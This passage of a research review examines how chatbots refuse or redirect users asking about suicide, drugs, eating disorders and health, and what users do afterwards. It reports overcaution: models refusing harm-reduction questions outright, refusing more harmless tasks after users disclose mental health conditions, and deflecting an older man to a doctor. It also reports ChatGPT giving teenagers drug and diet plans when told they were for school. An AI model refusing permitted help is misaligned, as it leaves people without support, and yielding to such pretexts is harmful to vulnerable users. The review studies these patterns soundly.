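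Nepal and colleagues don't say how much persistence is right, so the decline isn't necessarily a loss of safety. They think it hard to justify dropping the subject after one "no", but they also found that repetition alone fell short. Their simulated user declined every referral whatever the chatbot wrote, so no amount of persistence could succeed, and a score of 10 is the top of the scale but not necessarily the ideal. Theories of help-seeking conflict on whether persisting helps. To find the right level, researchers would have to vary the number of repetitions with real people and record how many reached help.

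Other features of the audit limit what it can show about ordinary use. Nepal and colleagues used programming interfaces with no hidden instructions to the chatbot, while the consumer apps may add instructions and safety layers. Unlike real people, the simulated user never softened, explained itself or changed its mind. A language model scored the content of the replies, and the researchers checked its scores against one human rater's on 100 of them. The persistence figures are more reliable, because two separate models agreed 98.6% of the time on whether a reply contained a referral.

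Chatbots are changing so quickly that older audits are now a poor guide to what users will see. Kelly and colleagues, whose search ended in December 2025, found that no chatbot volunteered advice to keep dangerous items out of reach. Nine months later, GPT-5.6 Luna gave such advice in 97.3% of its replies to a user who was declining help.

### Drugs, eating disorders and sex

Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot should recommend some kind of help to a user with suicidal thoughts. People disagree about whether it should give information about drugs at all, and plain refusals are easier to find on that topic.

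In *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models*, Choo, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested four chatbots in July 2025 on filters that people who inject crushed tablets can use to lower their risk of infection. They asked 12 questions, including how to use a filter, what to do about a sore vein, and where to get filters in Melbourne and two regional towns. They scored the replies against guidance from leading harm reduction services.

 

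Gemini 2.5 Flash earned 87% of the available points, ChatGPT-4o earned 77%, a version of DeepSeek R1 earned 22%, and Llama 4 earned 18%. When asked how to use a filter, the two lowest-scoring models refused outright. Llama 4 replied, "Sorry, I can't help you with this request at the moment." Neither gave a reason or suggested where else to find help.

In this audit, the chatbots that refused were also the worst at directing people to better help, though the case for refusing assumes that people will go on to find it. On the questions about local services and supplies, Llama 4 earned 25.0% of the points and DeepSeek R1 16.7%, while ChatGPT-4o and Gemini earned about 80%. DeepSeek R1 also discouraged using filters at all, advice that could raise the risk of infection. The audit is small, and newer models have replaced all four. *HRIPBench* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger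 test of harm reduction answers, with 2,160 items.

A deflection can give accurate safety advice but little help. In *Intelligent virtual agents in psychotherapy*, experts reviewed a virtual therapist's reply to a user who asked where to get a drug meant only for medical settings. The reply warned of the danger and recommended speaking to a doctor or pharmacist. The experts judged the warning medically accurate but faulted the reply for offering no practical support or referral and for not acknowledging that the person might be in crisis.

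Eating disorders are the clearest case for refusing. Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, wrote 11,712 prompts that combined a statement about the user with a request about food. Specialists would regard any compliant answer to some of these combinations as unsafe, such as a disclosed eating disorder followed by a request for a very restrictive diet. None of the three models tested refused these consistently. A clinician on the team reviewed a sample and marked 68.2% of replies in risky contexts as unsafe. The models were small open ones from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about the leading chatbots. Whatever the rates, a person with anorexia is harmed by getting the diet they asked for, and would also be harmed if they were refused and then got the same diet from a website.

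None of this shows how chatbots handle questions about contraception or abortion. Abortion is legal in some places and a crime in others, and a filter meant for sexual content might block a question about condoms, so chatbots could refuse these questions more or less often than questions about drugs.

### Who is asking

Chatbots also respond differently to the same problem depending on who seems to be asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on 19 mental health cases, each written in three versions, as a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a loved one and a person describing themselves. The models were asked five questions about each version and gave 35,055 replies in total. The replies advised consulting a professional 95% of the time when a patient or caregiver was asking and 66% of the time when a clinician was, and all 41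 models showed this difference.

Advice to see a professional is not a refusal, and most of these replies went on to recommend treatments. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because human coders often disagreed about whether a reply contained such advice. A finding on binge-eating disorder, for which only one medicine is approved in the United States, is more informative. When asked simply what it would recommend, the model mentioned that medicine in 92% of replies to clinicians, 36% of replies to caregivers and 18% of replies to patients. The figure for patients rose to 79% when they asked specifically about medicines.

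So the models had the information but usually left it out unless the patient knew to ask. Users could not tell that such an answer was incomplete, and a survey about refusals would not detect it. Reasonable caution may explain part of the gap. The clinician's version named the diagnosis, while the patient's version described symptoms in casual language, and an adviser might reasonably withhold a drug name until someone had confirmed what was wrong.

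*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested whether AI agents refuse more often when a user discloses a mental health condition. The agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps, using tools such as web search) received 176 harmless tasks with no biography of the user, a short biography, or the same biography plus "I have a mental health condition." Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the tasks with no biography, 38.1% with the biography and 46.0% with the biography and disclosure. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 19.3%, 27.8% and 32.4%, respectively.

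More than half of the increase in both models came from the ordinary biography, which mentioned only an office job and some hobbies. Disclosing a mental health condition had a modest further effect that didn't hold up reliably across models after statistical correction. A smaller test that substituted a physical disability or chronic illness did not consistently produce the same result, which suggests that something specific to mental health may matter. The tasks were harmless counterparts of malicious ones, not health questions, which may explain why refusals were so common to begin with. If the pattern carries over to health conversations, people who are open about their mental health would meet more refusals than people who hide it, and would have a reason to say less next time.

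Users' age made little difference in Rein and colleagues' benchmark, where models scored 0.707 on conversations with users under 18 and 0.710 on those with adults. The Standard's report also describes a 2025 test in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds. ChatGPT typically warned them about risky behaviour, but gave detailed plans for drug use or restrictive diets once they said it was for a presentation or school project, so a determined teenager could have got the plans by retrying. McBain doubted that most real conversations involve such trickery.

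### What benchmarks and laws count

Most benchmarks score the text of the reply, and developers tend to improve what benchmarks score. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, examined nine leading models and found that they rarely replaced a flat refusal with general information that left out the risky details. The scoring models that developers use in training also scored these partial answers too low. *PsychoSafe* (2026) offers 8,019 examples for teaching models to refuse more supportively, and a language model rated the resulting refusals as much better. The paper cautions that these ratings are not direct evidence that users are safer.

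Attempts to estimate harm to people from chatbots' replies also lack data on what users do next. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) includes a trial benchmark on the mental health of American adolescents, which multiplies the models' failure rates by estimates of how many young people might be exposed. The result helps rank problems by importance, but it doesn't estimate how many people come to harm, which would require knowing what they did after reading the reply. Tang and colleagues also place the last phase of users' experience of a refusal after the reply.

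State laws, like the benchmarks, focus on what the chatbot does. As Nepal and colleagues note, California has required companion chatbots since January 2026 to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Under the statute, SB 243, as passed in 2025, operators must also report each year, starting in July 2027, how many of these referrals they issued, but not how many people used them. Illinois prohibited AI from providing therapy in August 2025, which gives companies a reason to refuse requests rather than the reason to make referrals that California's law provides. Nepal and colleagues found that current laws do not specify what a chatbot should do after a user declines a referral.

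The number of referrals issued could therefore rise without anyone getting more help. In Nepal and colleagues' script, the user turns down outside help ten times, so a chatbot that kept recommending it would do so eleven times. The operator could count that conversation in its annual report as one referral or as eleven, even though the user never reached outside help.

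## What users say they did after a refusal

Researchers have to rely on users to report what they did after a refusal, and few have asked about refusals specifically. The most direct study, by Tang and colleagues, is small. In August 2025 they surveyed 32 Americans who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. Only 13 of the 32 users had been refused themselves. The researchers then interviewed 16 of the survey's participants, six of them users.

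Thirteen out of 32 is 41%, but this isn't an estimate of how often users encounter refusals. Tang and colleagues recruited participants partly through Reddit posts that explained the study's purpose, and people with a refusal to complain about were probably more likely to respond.

Most of the study's numbers come from people rating refusals that had happened to someone else. On a seven-point scale from harmful to helpful, users gave an average rating of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. These averages are hard to compare because the samples were small and the two groups were partly judging different refusals. Users rated scenarios that matched their own use of chatbots, while professionals rated scenarios assigned at random.

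Both groups rated the effect of refusals as better over days or months (4.07 on average) than within the first few hours (3.49). This fits the idea that a refusal hurts at first and helps later, but the longer-term rating is only just above neutral, and participants were predicting how a stranger would feel months afterwards.

The seven scenarios Tang and colleagues used lean towards bad experiences, because people rarely post about a refusal that did them good. The researchers searched Reddit and news sites for 15 AI products together with words such as "refuse" and "guardrails". Of 2,791 results, 18 were first-hand or reported accounts of refusals in a mental health conversation, and the researchers condensed these into the scenarios. Most of the Reddit posts about being refused help were about therapists, doctors and crisis services instead of chatbots.

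### Six users and the four paths

The interviews come closer to showing what people did. One man, aged 46 to 55, had come to see ChatGPT as a friend, and he was angry and sad when it would no longer talk to him about something. Looking back, he thought it "did the right thing" by telling him to seek help, and he wished he had listened earlier. He called himself lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. His account is the nearest to a case of someone being redirected to help, but Tang and colleagues do not report whether he went to either place.

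The user who moved from ChatGPT to Gemini had been using ChatGPT for spiritual guidance as well as support. When she was considering ritual uses of a prayer, ChatGPT told her that it could not break curses for her. She found such replies insulting and thought they reflected a narrowly Western view of religion. This was a case of displacement, in which a refusal pushed her to another source even though the subject posed no obvious danger.

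A younger man wanted ChatGPT to take his side in an online conflict and felt betrayed when it would not. He later reasoned that it was "just a machine trying to be safe", but said, "I still felt like nobody could help me." It sounds like he was starting to withdraw, though he did not say whether he stopped looking for help.

His account also shows why a user's acceptance of a refusal is a poor measure of its effect. He understood the refusal but still felt he had nowhere to turn. Researchers who asked him only whether the chatbot had behaved reasonably might have counted his case as a success.

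None of the users Tang and colleagues quote describes rewording a request and trying again. This is odd, because retrying is the easiest of the four paths. Perhaps people don't think it worth mentioning to an interviewer. If so, company records would be a better source.

Several users described shame or a loss of trust, which might affect what they do next time. One woman said that the first flat refusal "feels awful" and that many users experience refusals as blame. Part of this reaction may come from knowing that a machine is speaking. TechTarget's *Rewrites needed as patients say mental health chatbots are judgmental* describes an experiment in which Ryan Raimi and colleagues showed nearly 2,000 people the same messages from a therapist to a client with depression. People who believed a chatbot had written the messages found them more judgmental than people who believed a human had. The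 messages were not refusals, and the participants were onlookers. Still, many people turn to chatbots to avoid judgment, and a refusal that feels judgmental would deny them that.

### Referrals that users could not or would not use

In these interviews, how users felt about a referral depended a good deal on whether they could use it. The man who lived near the crisis centre came to accept his. The woman who had felt shame saw little use in the 988 crisis line. It had once checked her location, which felt to her like an invasion of privacy, and she worried that a call could bring police to someone's door for a welfare check. American crisis lines can in fact trace a caller's location and send police without the caller's consent when they judge that the caller is in imminent danger.

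Another user, a man over 65, mentioned during an ordinary conversation about ageing that one drink now made him tired, though a couple had not when he was young. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. "I know I can see a doctor. I'm not stupid", he told the interviewers. He compared the reply to the label on painkillers that tells people to see a doctor if a headache lasts more than three days, advice he believed almost nobody follows.

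He also began to wonder what the chatbot might do with what he had told it. Little was at stake in that conversation, but someone who gets this reply after mentioning one drink has less reason to mention heavier drinking later.

The professionals still generally favoured referral. One argued that a user in distress can misread any reply. That is a fair reason not to assume an answer is safe, but a weaker reason to offer only a referral, because a chatbot can refer the user and keep talking.

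The same professional gave what may be the best reason for caution about refusals. Therapists sometimes have to act on a client's suicidal intent against the client's wishes. Clients often feel betrayed, and some say they won't tell the therapist anything again in case the police come. A therapist who already has a relationship with the client can try to repair the damage, but the professional doubted that an AI could. In the four-path calculation, the damage would appear as less willingness to disclose in the next crisis.

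Some professionals suggested ways to make a referral less final. One suggested asking the user which of two crisis services they could imagine using, so that they choose instead of being told what to do. Another suggested having the chatbot check later whom the user had called. Tang and colleagues collected these as design ideas and did not test them.

A refusal can be defensible and still miss the user's problem. In one scenario, a user asked where to find methamphetamine. A therapist who reviewed the case understood why a chatbot would disengage, but said that in a clinic she would ask what the person wanted from the drug. She imagined someone whose landlord would accept the drug instead of rent. Useful redirection would lead that person to housing help, which a standard referral to addiction treatment would not provide.

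### What people did after using AI in a crisis

Ajmani and colleagues asked 53 people to describe the most memorable time they had turned to AI in a mental health crisis, including what they did afterwards. They recruited the respondents in May and June 2025 through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a non-profit organisation. Their question is close to asking what users do after a refusal, but most respondents had received some kind of answer, and 79.2% were satisfied with it.

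Afterwards, 22% used a coping skill that the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. The 38% who turned to another person give a rough estimate of how many people reach human help after an AI answers them in a crisis. KFF's poll of general users cannot provide that estimate. One respondent described the chatbot as a bridge that got them through until they could call their regular therapist in the morning.

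The figure probably overstates how much the chatbots helped. People who read a mental health charity's newsletter are already looking for help, and they may be more likely to remember episodes that ended well. Only four of the respondents reported active suicidal thoughts at the time. There was also no comparison group, so some of those who called a therapist in the morning might have done so even without a chatbot.

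None of the 53 reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. More than half had never tried a helpline, and only three said they would often or always be likely to use one in a crisis. Because the sample is small, a low rate of calling is still possible. If 3% of people in such crises called a helpline, a sample of 53 would contain no callers about one time in five. But a high rate is very unlikely among people like these, and the result suggests that a crisis-line number alone leads few of them to contact a helpline.

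Another 16% went to sleep after the conversation. The danger may well have eased, as Ajmani and colleagues infer, but one of these respondents had been frustrated by repeated helpline advice, and in that case going to sleep looks more like withdrawing for the night. This experience may not be rare, since Nepal and colleagues found that some chatbots keep making referrals after the user has declined ten.

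### People with recent suicidal thoughts

In a larger survey, most users had professional help as well as AI. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) covered 202 American adults who had used AI for emotional support and had recent mental health problems. About half had wished to be dead or thought about killing themselves in the past year. Yet 71.3% had a therapist, took psychiatric medication or did both, and only 15.3% had gone without professional care all year.

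Participants could choose several reasons for having used AI.

| Reason for using AI for emotional support | Share choosing it |
| --- | --- |
| Did not want to burden or worry another person | 62.4% |
| Worried about judgment or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Had no one they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Could not afford professional support | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional support soon enough | 29.2% |
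| Did not think the concern was serious enough for a professional | 27.7% |
| Afraid of what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

Not wanting to burden someone was also the reason that participants most often named as the most important, although only 17.8% did so. Many of these people had someone to talk to and were protecting that person. The fears about professionals could be quite practical. One participant cares for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and said nobody would be there to watch him if she went into hospital. (The survey offered four reasons to do with other people and only two to do with cost or waiting, which makes the social reasons look somewhat more dominant than they may be.)

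Most of the participants already had a professional or a prescription, so telling them that professionals exist added little. A referral that responded to their fear of being a burden, or explained what a crisis line does with a caller's information, would address what was holding them back.

For a minority of users, a refusal could remove their only source of support. About 33 participants (16.3%) agreed that AI was the only support they used for their mental health, and 70% of these had had suicidal thoughts or wishes in the past year, compared with 48% of the others. Among participants outside professional care, 81% said AI substituted for support they would otherwise seek, but so did 56% of those in care. These figures could also be used to defend refusals, since users might return to other support if the AI declined to help. Varadarajan and colleagues could not tell whether AI had displaced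 other support or helped people who had no other support.

They also compared what participants said AI had done with what participants said they did afterwards. In total, 89.1% of participants said AI had suggested professional or crisis support at least occasionally, and most of them approved. (The paper's text puts approval at 97.9%, but its full breakdown gives 80.3%, with another 18.0% answering that it depends.) Participants who received this suggestion more often were no more likely to report contacting a professional. The odds ratio was 1.09, where 1 means no association, and the plausible range was 0.66 to 1.86.

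Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with twice the odds of having contacted a trusted person. They were also more strongly associated with contacting a professional than professional referrals were.

This is surprising under the interpersonal theory of suicide, given how many participants feared being a burden. Perhaps the suggestion made them feel it was all right to call. A more ordinary explanation is that a chatbot suggests calling a sister when the user has mentioned one, and people who get on with their sister are more likely to call her. The survey collected all its answers at one time and from memory, so it can't separate the two explanations. The range is also too wide to rule out a useful effect of professional referrals.

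Varadarajan and colleagues then asked participants to rank six replies to someone who tells a chatbot that they are thinking about killing themselves and partly want to do it. The favourite reply acknowledged what the person had said and then showed crisis resources. Participants disagreed about connecting the person to a human at once, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

The researchers used these rankings to score how strongly each participant preferred resources and handoffs to replies that mainly continued the conversation, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average score was +1.30 among participants with no suicidal thoughts or wishes in the past year, +0.54 among those with any, and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of high risk. The pattern resembles help negation. As a group, the highest-risk participants ranked the two kinds of reply about equally, so they were not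 opposed to crisis resources. They were also ranking replies to a hypothetical person, and might want something else during a crisis of their own.

None of the six replies was a refusal, and neither was any of the 15 chatbot behaviours participants reported on. The researchers built the survey from 230 Reddit posts, and their coding rules counted refusals made for safety reasons as referrals to experts. The same category could therefore include people who got both a phone number and a conversation and people who got only a phone number.

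The item closest to a deflection was "generic or repetitive responses". Of the participants, 81.2% had received them, and 64% of those said an AI should not reply that way. People who received them more often also reported worse outcomes, such as feeling more alone or more stuck. The correlation was moderate (0.37), and people in a worse state may notice generic replies more. Even so, it suggests that generic replies deserve as much attention as open refusals, especially since audits find generic replies far more often.

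### Whether people see a doctor afterwards

National polls have asked directly about follow-up after ordinary health questions. TechTarget reports that in KFF's early 2026 poll, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health information followed up with a provider, compared with 42% of those who had asked about mental health. The gap might reflect cost, the shortage of therapists, stigma or the fact that many emotional problems don't call for a professional.

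Follow-up figures of this kind don't show whether the AI made a visit more or less likely. Gallup and the non-profit West Health came closer in *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, which asked whether AI advice had led people not to see a provider they "otherwise would have seen". FOX 29's *AI shaping our health care decisions* reports that 14% said yes. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, put the number at about 14 million adults.

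This is some of the better evidence for redirection, because it suggests that answers keep some people away from doctors. If the AI had declined to answer, some of these people would presumably have gone, but fewer than the full 14%, since many would have found the same reassurance through a search engine. Refusing would also have had a drawback, since 22% in the same poll believed that AI had helped them identify a concern sooner, and some of them may have gone to a doctor because of it.

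Skipping a visit can also be the right decision. PBS describes an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week and uses ChatGPT and Copilot to decide whether an ailment justifies taking time off for an appointment. If the ailment is minor and the advice is sound, skipping the appointment does her no harm. The poll did not establish how many of the skipped visits were needed.

Some people who used AI for health might not go to a clinic after a refusal. HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026) reports that 27% of recent users did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% were unable to pay. FOX 29's report adds that 21% had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider. People in that last group may feel dismissed again when a chatbot declines to discuss a symptom and recommends a doctor.

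After a refusal, users may turn to sources that are followed by even less medical care. In a later KFF poll, only 36% of people who looked for health information on social media said they checked with a doctor afterwards most or all of the time. The question was worded differently from the one about AI, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. In the social media poll, 17% of users said that cost or having no regular provider was a major reason for looking there. The share rose to a third among LGBT adults and among people without insurance. If an AI refused to help users in these groups, they could easily find another source but would have difficulty following a referral.

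### Drugs, sex and younger users

These studies barely cover drugs and sex. Tang and colleagues discussed the request for methamphetamine with professionals and left sexual and romantic role-play out of their scenarios. The older man's remark about alcohol came up by chance. Ajmani and colleagues did not study crises involving drug use. Both teams, like Varadarajan and colleagues, surveyed only adults, so none of the three studies can show what teenagers do after a refusal.

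In the Belgian survey by Bernaerts and colleagues, about a fifth of the 349 people who used chatbots for mental health support had discussed intimacy or sexuality with one. Negative experiences of any kind were uncommon, reported by 11% of the 276 members of the public and 4% of the 73 students. Refusals were not among the main complaints, which included feeling misunderstood, excessive flattery and incorrect information.

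The Belgian results suggest that many people use chatbots for sensitive subjects without a refusal they remember, which helps balance scenarios drawn from online complaints. Bernaerts and colleagues did not report negative experiences by topic, so the results do not show what happened to users who asked about sex.

A referral can fail an LGBTQ user even when friends and family are nearby. One of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents was in distress about their identity, had not come out, and described the area as homophobic and their social circle as judgmental. Advice to confide in a relative would have been useless or dangerous to them. A chatbot could learn this by asking, but only if the conversation continued long enough for the user to explain.

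### The people who gave up

All these surveys depend on memory, and refusals are easy to misremember. Varadarajan and colleagues asked about a whole year, and Ajmani and colleagues protected privacy by not collecting chat transcripts. Tang and colleagues found that Reddit users often wrote that a chatbot had "stopped working" when they had not recognised a refusal as a safety measure. Such users would answer no if a survey asked whether a chatbot had refused them.

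A harder problem is that surveys of current users miss people who quit after a refusal. Suppose 1,000 people try a chatbot for emotional support, 200 of them meet a refusal in the first conversation, and 100 of those never go back. In a survey of the remaining 900, about 11% would report a refusal, although the true share was 20%. The survey would also miss all 100 people who quit, who make up half of those who met a refusal.

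Some studies exclude people who have rarely used AI for support. For *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, Luo, Wang and colleagues surveyed 270 people in 29 countries who used ChatGPT for emotional support in 2024, leaving out anyone who had done so only once or twice. Just one participant rated it not helpful at all. The exclusion is reasonable for a study of regular users, but we can learn almost nothing from the survey about how people react to a first refusal.

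Tang and colleagues' sample probably has the opposite bias, with too many people who have a grievance. Neither recruitment method is likely to reach someone who asked one question, was refused and closed the app, because that person may not think of themselves as a chatbot user. A poll of all adults, like KFF's, could identify these people if it asked respondents whether a chatbot had ever declined to help with a health question and what they did that day.

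## Randomised experiments on refusals and referrals

Randomised experiments can show whether a chatbot's reply caused what people did next, which surveys leave open. Researchers have run two kinds that are relevant to refusals. In field trials, they gave people in a suicidal crisis different forms of referral and tried to find out who used them. In online experiments, they showed volunteers differently worded refusals and asked for their opinions.

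### Uptake in the Koko trial

Jaroszewski and colleagues ran their trial on Koko, an online peer-support service, in August and September 2017. Koko's software randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions. It flagged 1,580 of them for posts that suggested a crisis, with human moderators deciding the uncertain cases. All 1,580 saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. The control group then carried on using Koko. The treatment group also got a barrier reduction intervention, a short automated exchange in which the software asks why a person would not use a referral and responds to the reason.

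The exchange opened with "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" The 21.8% who answered "very likely" skipped the rest, and the others saw a menu of common concerns. The most common choice was wanting only to chat, followed by not wanting the police called (42.5%). Users who tapped a concern got two or three sentences in reply. Those worried about the police, for example, read that emergency services turn up in fewer than 1% of cases.

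Five hours later, Koko asked people whether they had tried any of the services. Their answers measure uptake, meaning use of the services they were referred to.

| | List and barrier reduction | List only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged as in crisis | 775 | 805 |
| Answered the follow-up | 325 | 327 |
| Said they had used a service | 159 | 130 |
| Uptake among those who answered | 48.9% | 39.8% |
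| Uptake if everyone else used nothing | 20.5% | 16.1% |

The last two rows use the same 159 and 130 service users. Only 41.3% of the flagged users answered, so counting the rest as non-users more than doubles each group's denominator. Because the response rate was almost the same in both groups, the treatment group's rate of service use remains about a quarter higher, but the absolute gap shrinks from 9.1 percentage points to 4.4. Koko would gain one extra service user for every 11 people given the intervention at the higher estimate, and one for every 23 at the lower.

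The true rates probably lie between the two rows, since some people who ignored the follow-up must have used a service. A more serious worry is that the silent users in one group may have been more likely to use a service than those in the other. If 20% of the silent control users had tried a service but only 13% of the silent treatment users had, the intervention would have had no effect. This could happen if people whom Koko had just tried to persuade were too embarrassed to reply that they had done nothing. Filling in the missing answers statistically barely changed Jaroszewski and colleagues' result, but that method relies on what they knew about people beforehand and can't account for embarrassment.

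It was also unclear what counted as "use". Among people who had told Koko that they were not in crisis and that the software had misread their post, 40.7% later said they had tried a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some of them had denied a real crisis. Some may also have counted opening a link and looking around as trying a service. In both the treatment and control groups, only about 5% of people named a suicide hotline. More named a crisis text line (18.5% of the treatment group and 14.4% of the control group), and about two-fifths of the reported use in each group was of a service that the data don't identify.

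It is also unclear which part of the exchange worked. People who read more of the messages were no more likely to use a service, and it made no difference which concern they read about. The control group was not asked how likely it was to use the services, so the question alone might have prompted people to act. The effect did not vary with suicidal thoughts, a plan or a past attempt, but the subgroups were too small for this to be much evidence against help negation.

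One of the three researchers, Robert Morris, co-founded Koko, which was then a for-profit company. The result is promising, but it needed independent replication because of this conflict of interest.

### An exercise in place of a phone number

Morris also worked on a second Koko experiment, which tested a larger change. In *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) noted that social media platforms often respond to words like "suicide" by showing a hotline, though there was little research on whether young people use it. They analysed data on 374 people whom Koko's chatbot had reached through platforms such as Tumblr and Discord. The control group got the number of a crisis hotline. The treatment group got an exercise of about a minute, in which they picked out their triggers and ways of coping, and listed people who could distract them or lift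 their mood. It ended with a safety plan to screenshot, which included hotline details.

People in the treatment group were more than twice as likely as those in the control group to report using the resources they had received. They also reported a larger fall in hopelessness ten minutes later.

The first comparison is much weaker than it looks because the two groups received different kinds of help. Someone in the Koko group could truthfully report using what they were given after hugging an animal, one of the suggested coping strategies, while someone in the control group had to contact a hotline. The experiment suggests that young people in distress will readily use help that starts at once in the app they already have open, but it doesn't show that twice as many people reached a human being.

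Other data from Koko fit that reading. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* (Dobias, 2022) reports on three self-help courses of five to eight minutes that Koko offered to Tumblr users. People completed them 6,179 times in about a year, and roughly 25% to 57% of those who started a course finished it. Hopelessness and self-hatred fell between the start and the end. The study had no control group, and the scores come only from people who finished, so the improvement may partly reflect who stayed. Still, thousands of people used help that took a few minutes and didn't involve talking to a stranger.

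This suggests that a chatbot that declines to discuss suicide could still help the user write a safety plan in the same window, an option between a full conversation and a phone number. This might suit people who would never call. Cohen and colleagues' main result can't show whether the plan makes them more or less likely to talk to someone later.

### The Dutch helpline trial

Around 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the website of the Dutch helpline 113 Suicide Prevention. About 70% score above the threshold for severe thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) tested whether barrier reduction, an idea taken from the Koko trial, could persuade more of them to follow the referral.

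Between October and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 1,222 visitors who had severe suicidal thoughts and little inclination to contact the helpline to a control or treatment group. Everyone first said why they might not want to talk to a counsellor. The control group then read general advice. The treatment group read a message matched to their reason, with one quotation from someone who had sought help and two from counsellors, and were told that the helpline gets about 450 requests for help a day. At the end, each person had to choose between buttons marked "exit" and "helpline".

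Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of the treatment group and 35.7% of the control group chose the helpline, a difference that chance could easily produce. The plausible range for the odds ratio was 0.64 to 1.18, which corresponds to a treatment rate of about 26% to 40%, given the control group's rate. An improvement of nine points, like the one among people who answered Koko's follow-up, is therefore unlikely. The tailored message did no better with men or with middle-aged people (40 to 70), the groups the helpline most wanted to reach.

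More of the treatment group also left early (39.5% compared with 34.2%). The difference is of borderline statistical significance, and may be simply because the tailored page was longer.

A similar idea seemed to work on Koko but failed in the Dutch trial, perhaps because asking people about using the services matters more than reassuring them. On Koko, only the treatment group had to think about whether they would use the services and what was stopping them. In the Dutch trial both groups did, so any benefit from being asked would have raised both rates equally. This would fit the finding on Koko that it didn't matter which messages people read. It might also help explain why a third of each Dutch group pressed the helpline button, when fewer than a tenth of ordinary test-takers reach the contact page. However, the trial's participants were volunteers, and a screen with two buttons is hard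 to overlook.

Another possible explanation is that the intervention helped less than users reported. Self-reports favoured it in both trials, but clicks, the only behaviour recorded directly, did not. People on Koko may have given a friendly bot the answers they thought were expected.

The two teams also addressed different barriers. Koko's messages corrected factual misconceptions where they could, such as the belief that a call brings the police. Jaroszewski and colleagues deliberately left out the belief that one is in no real danger. The most common reason in the Dutch trial was similar to that belief: "I don't think that my problems are serious enough", which 31.2% of the treatment group and 23.3% of the control group chose. All of these people had just scored above the threshold for severe suicidal thoughts. A few encouraging quotations may not be enough to change how people judge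 their own situation.

The two trials differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much of the effect comes from asking about barriers and how much from tailoring the response. A trial with three groups could separate these effects by giving one group only the referral, asking the second about barriers as well, and giving the third both the question and a tailored response. The result would matter for chatbots, which rarely ask about barriers. If asking produces most of the effect, they could get most of the benefit by adding a single sentence.

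### Why intentions run ahead of actions

The Dutch intervention increased how likely people said they were to contact the helpline, though it did not change what they clicked. Both groups averaged about 2.4 on a five-point scale beforehand. Afterwards the treatment group averaged 2.78 and the control group 2.55. Van der Burgt and colleagues found this encouraging, since some people may have made contact later. The helpline is anonymous, so they could not check. They also could not tell whether the people who clicked through talked to anyone.

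The trial's data allow a rough estimate of how much the rise in intention would affect helpline choice. Each extra point on the likelihood scale before the intervention was associated with 1.23 times the odds of choosing the helpline. After adjustment for other differences, the intervention raised the score by 0.22 points. If intention produced by a message works like the intention people arrived with, that would raise the share choosing the helpline from 35.7% to about 36.8%, or one extra person in roughly 90. A trial of 772 people had no real chance of detecting so small a change. The two findings are therefore compatible, since the rise in intention may be real but make almost no difference to what people do.

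In Koko's figures, users' stated intentions only partly matched what they later reported doing. Among treatment users who had said they were very likely to use a service, 69.0% reported using one, as did 43.3% of those who had been less sure. The less sure group was far larger, so it accounted for about 110 of the 159 treatment users who tried a service. A company that gave crisis lines only to people who sounded willing would therefore miss most of those who eventually use them. A user who declines a referral during a conversation may still use it later that night.

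The gap has ordinary causes. Saying "likely" is easy, while calling means finding somewhere private, perhaps waiting, and explaining oneself to a stranger. By then the worst may have passed, or the person may feel too exhausted to start again. People also tend to give the answer they think the questioner wants, particularly straight after reading a message meant to persuade them.

Nepal and colleagues cite a 2012 systematic review as evidence that other programmes that encourage people to seek help have improved attitudes towards seeking it but not, on average, the behaviour itself. This is a good reason not to judge a chatbot's referral by whether users say they would follow it.

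### Crisis-line notices in search results

Search engines and social networks were showing automatic referrals long before chatbots did. When Dobias collected data on Tumblr, a search for any of more than 1,300 terms brought up a notice with links to services such as the American suicide lifeline. The terms included slang and disguised spellings like "s3lf h@rm". These notices are probably the closest precedent for the hotline number in a chatbot's reply, since both give people a referral they did not ask for.

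Evidence on how many people use crisis-line referrals is thin. Nepal and colleagues, citing a 2023 randomised trial that used Google adverts, report that only a minority of people call when they see crisis-line information during a search about suicide, which could mean almost any share below half. On the Dutch suicide prevention website, fewer than 10% of test-takers went on to the contact page. That figure probably overstates how many people would make contact after seeing a search notice, because these visitors had already chosen to visit such a site, and opening a contact page is only a step towards making contact.

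The 39.8% uptake in the control group of the first Koko trial looks high compared with these results. It is based on what users told the service that had referred them, and it excludes those who didn't answer. Counting them as non-users lowers the figure to 16.1%, which is more consistent with the other results and with Ajmani and colleagues' survey, in which none of 53 people who had turned to AI in a crisis reported contacting a helpline.

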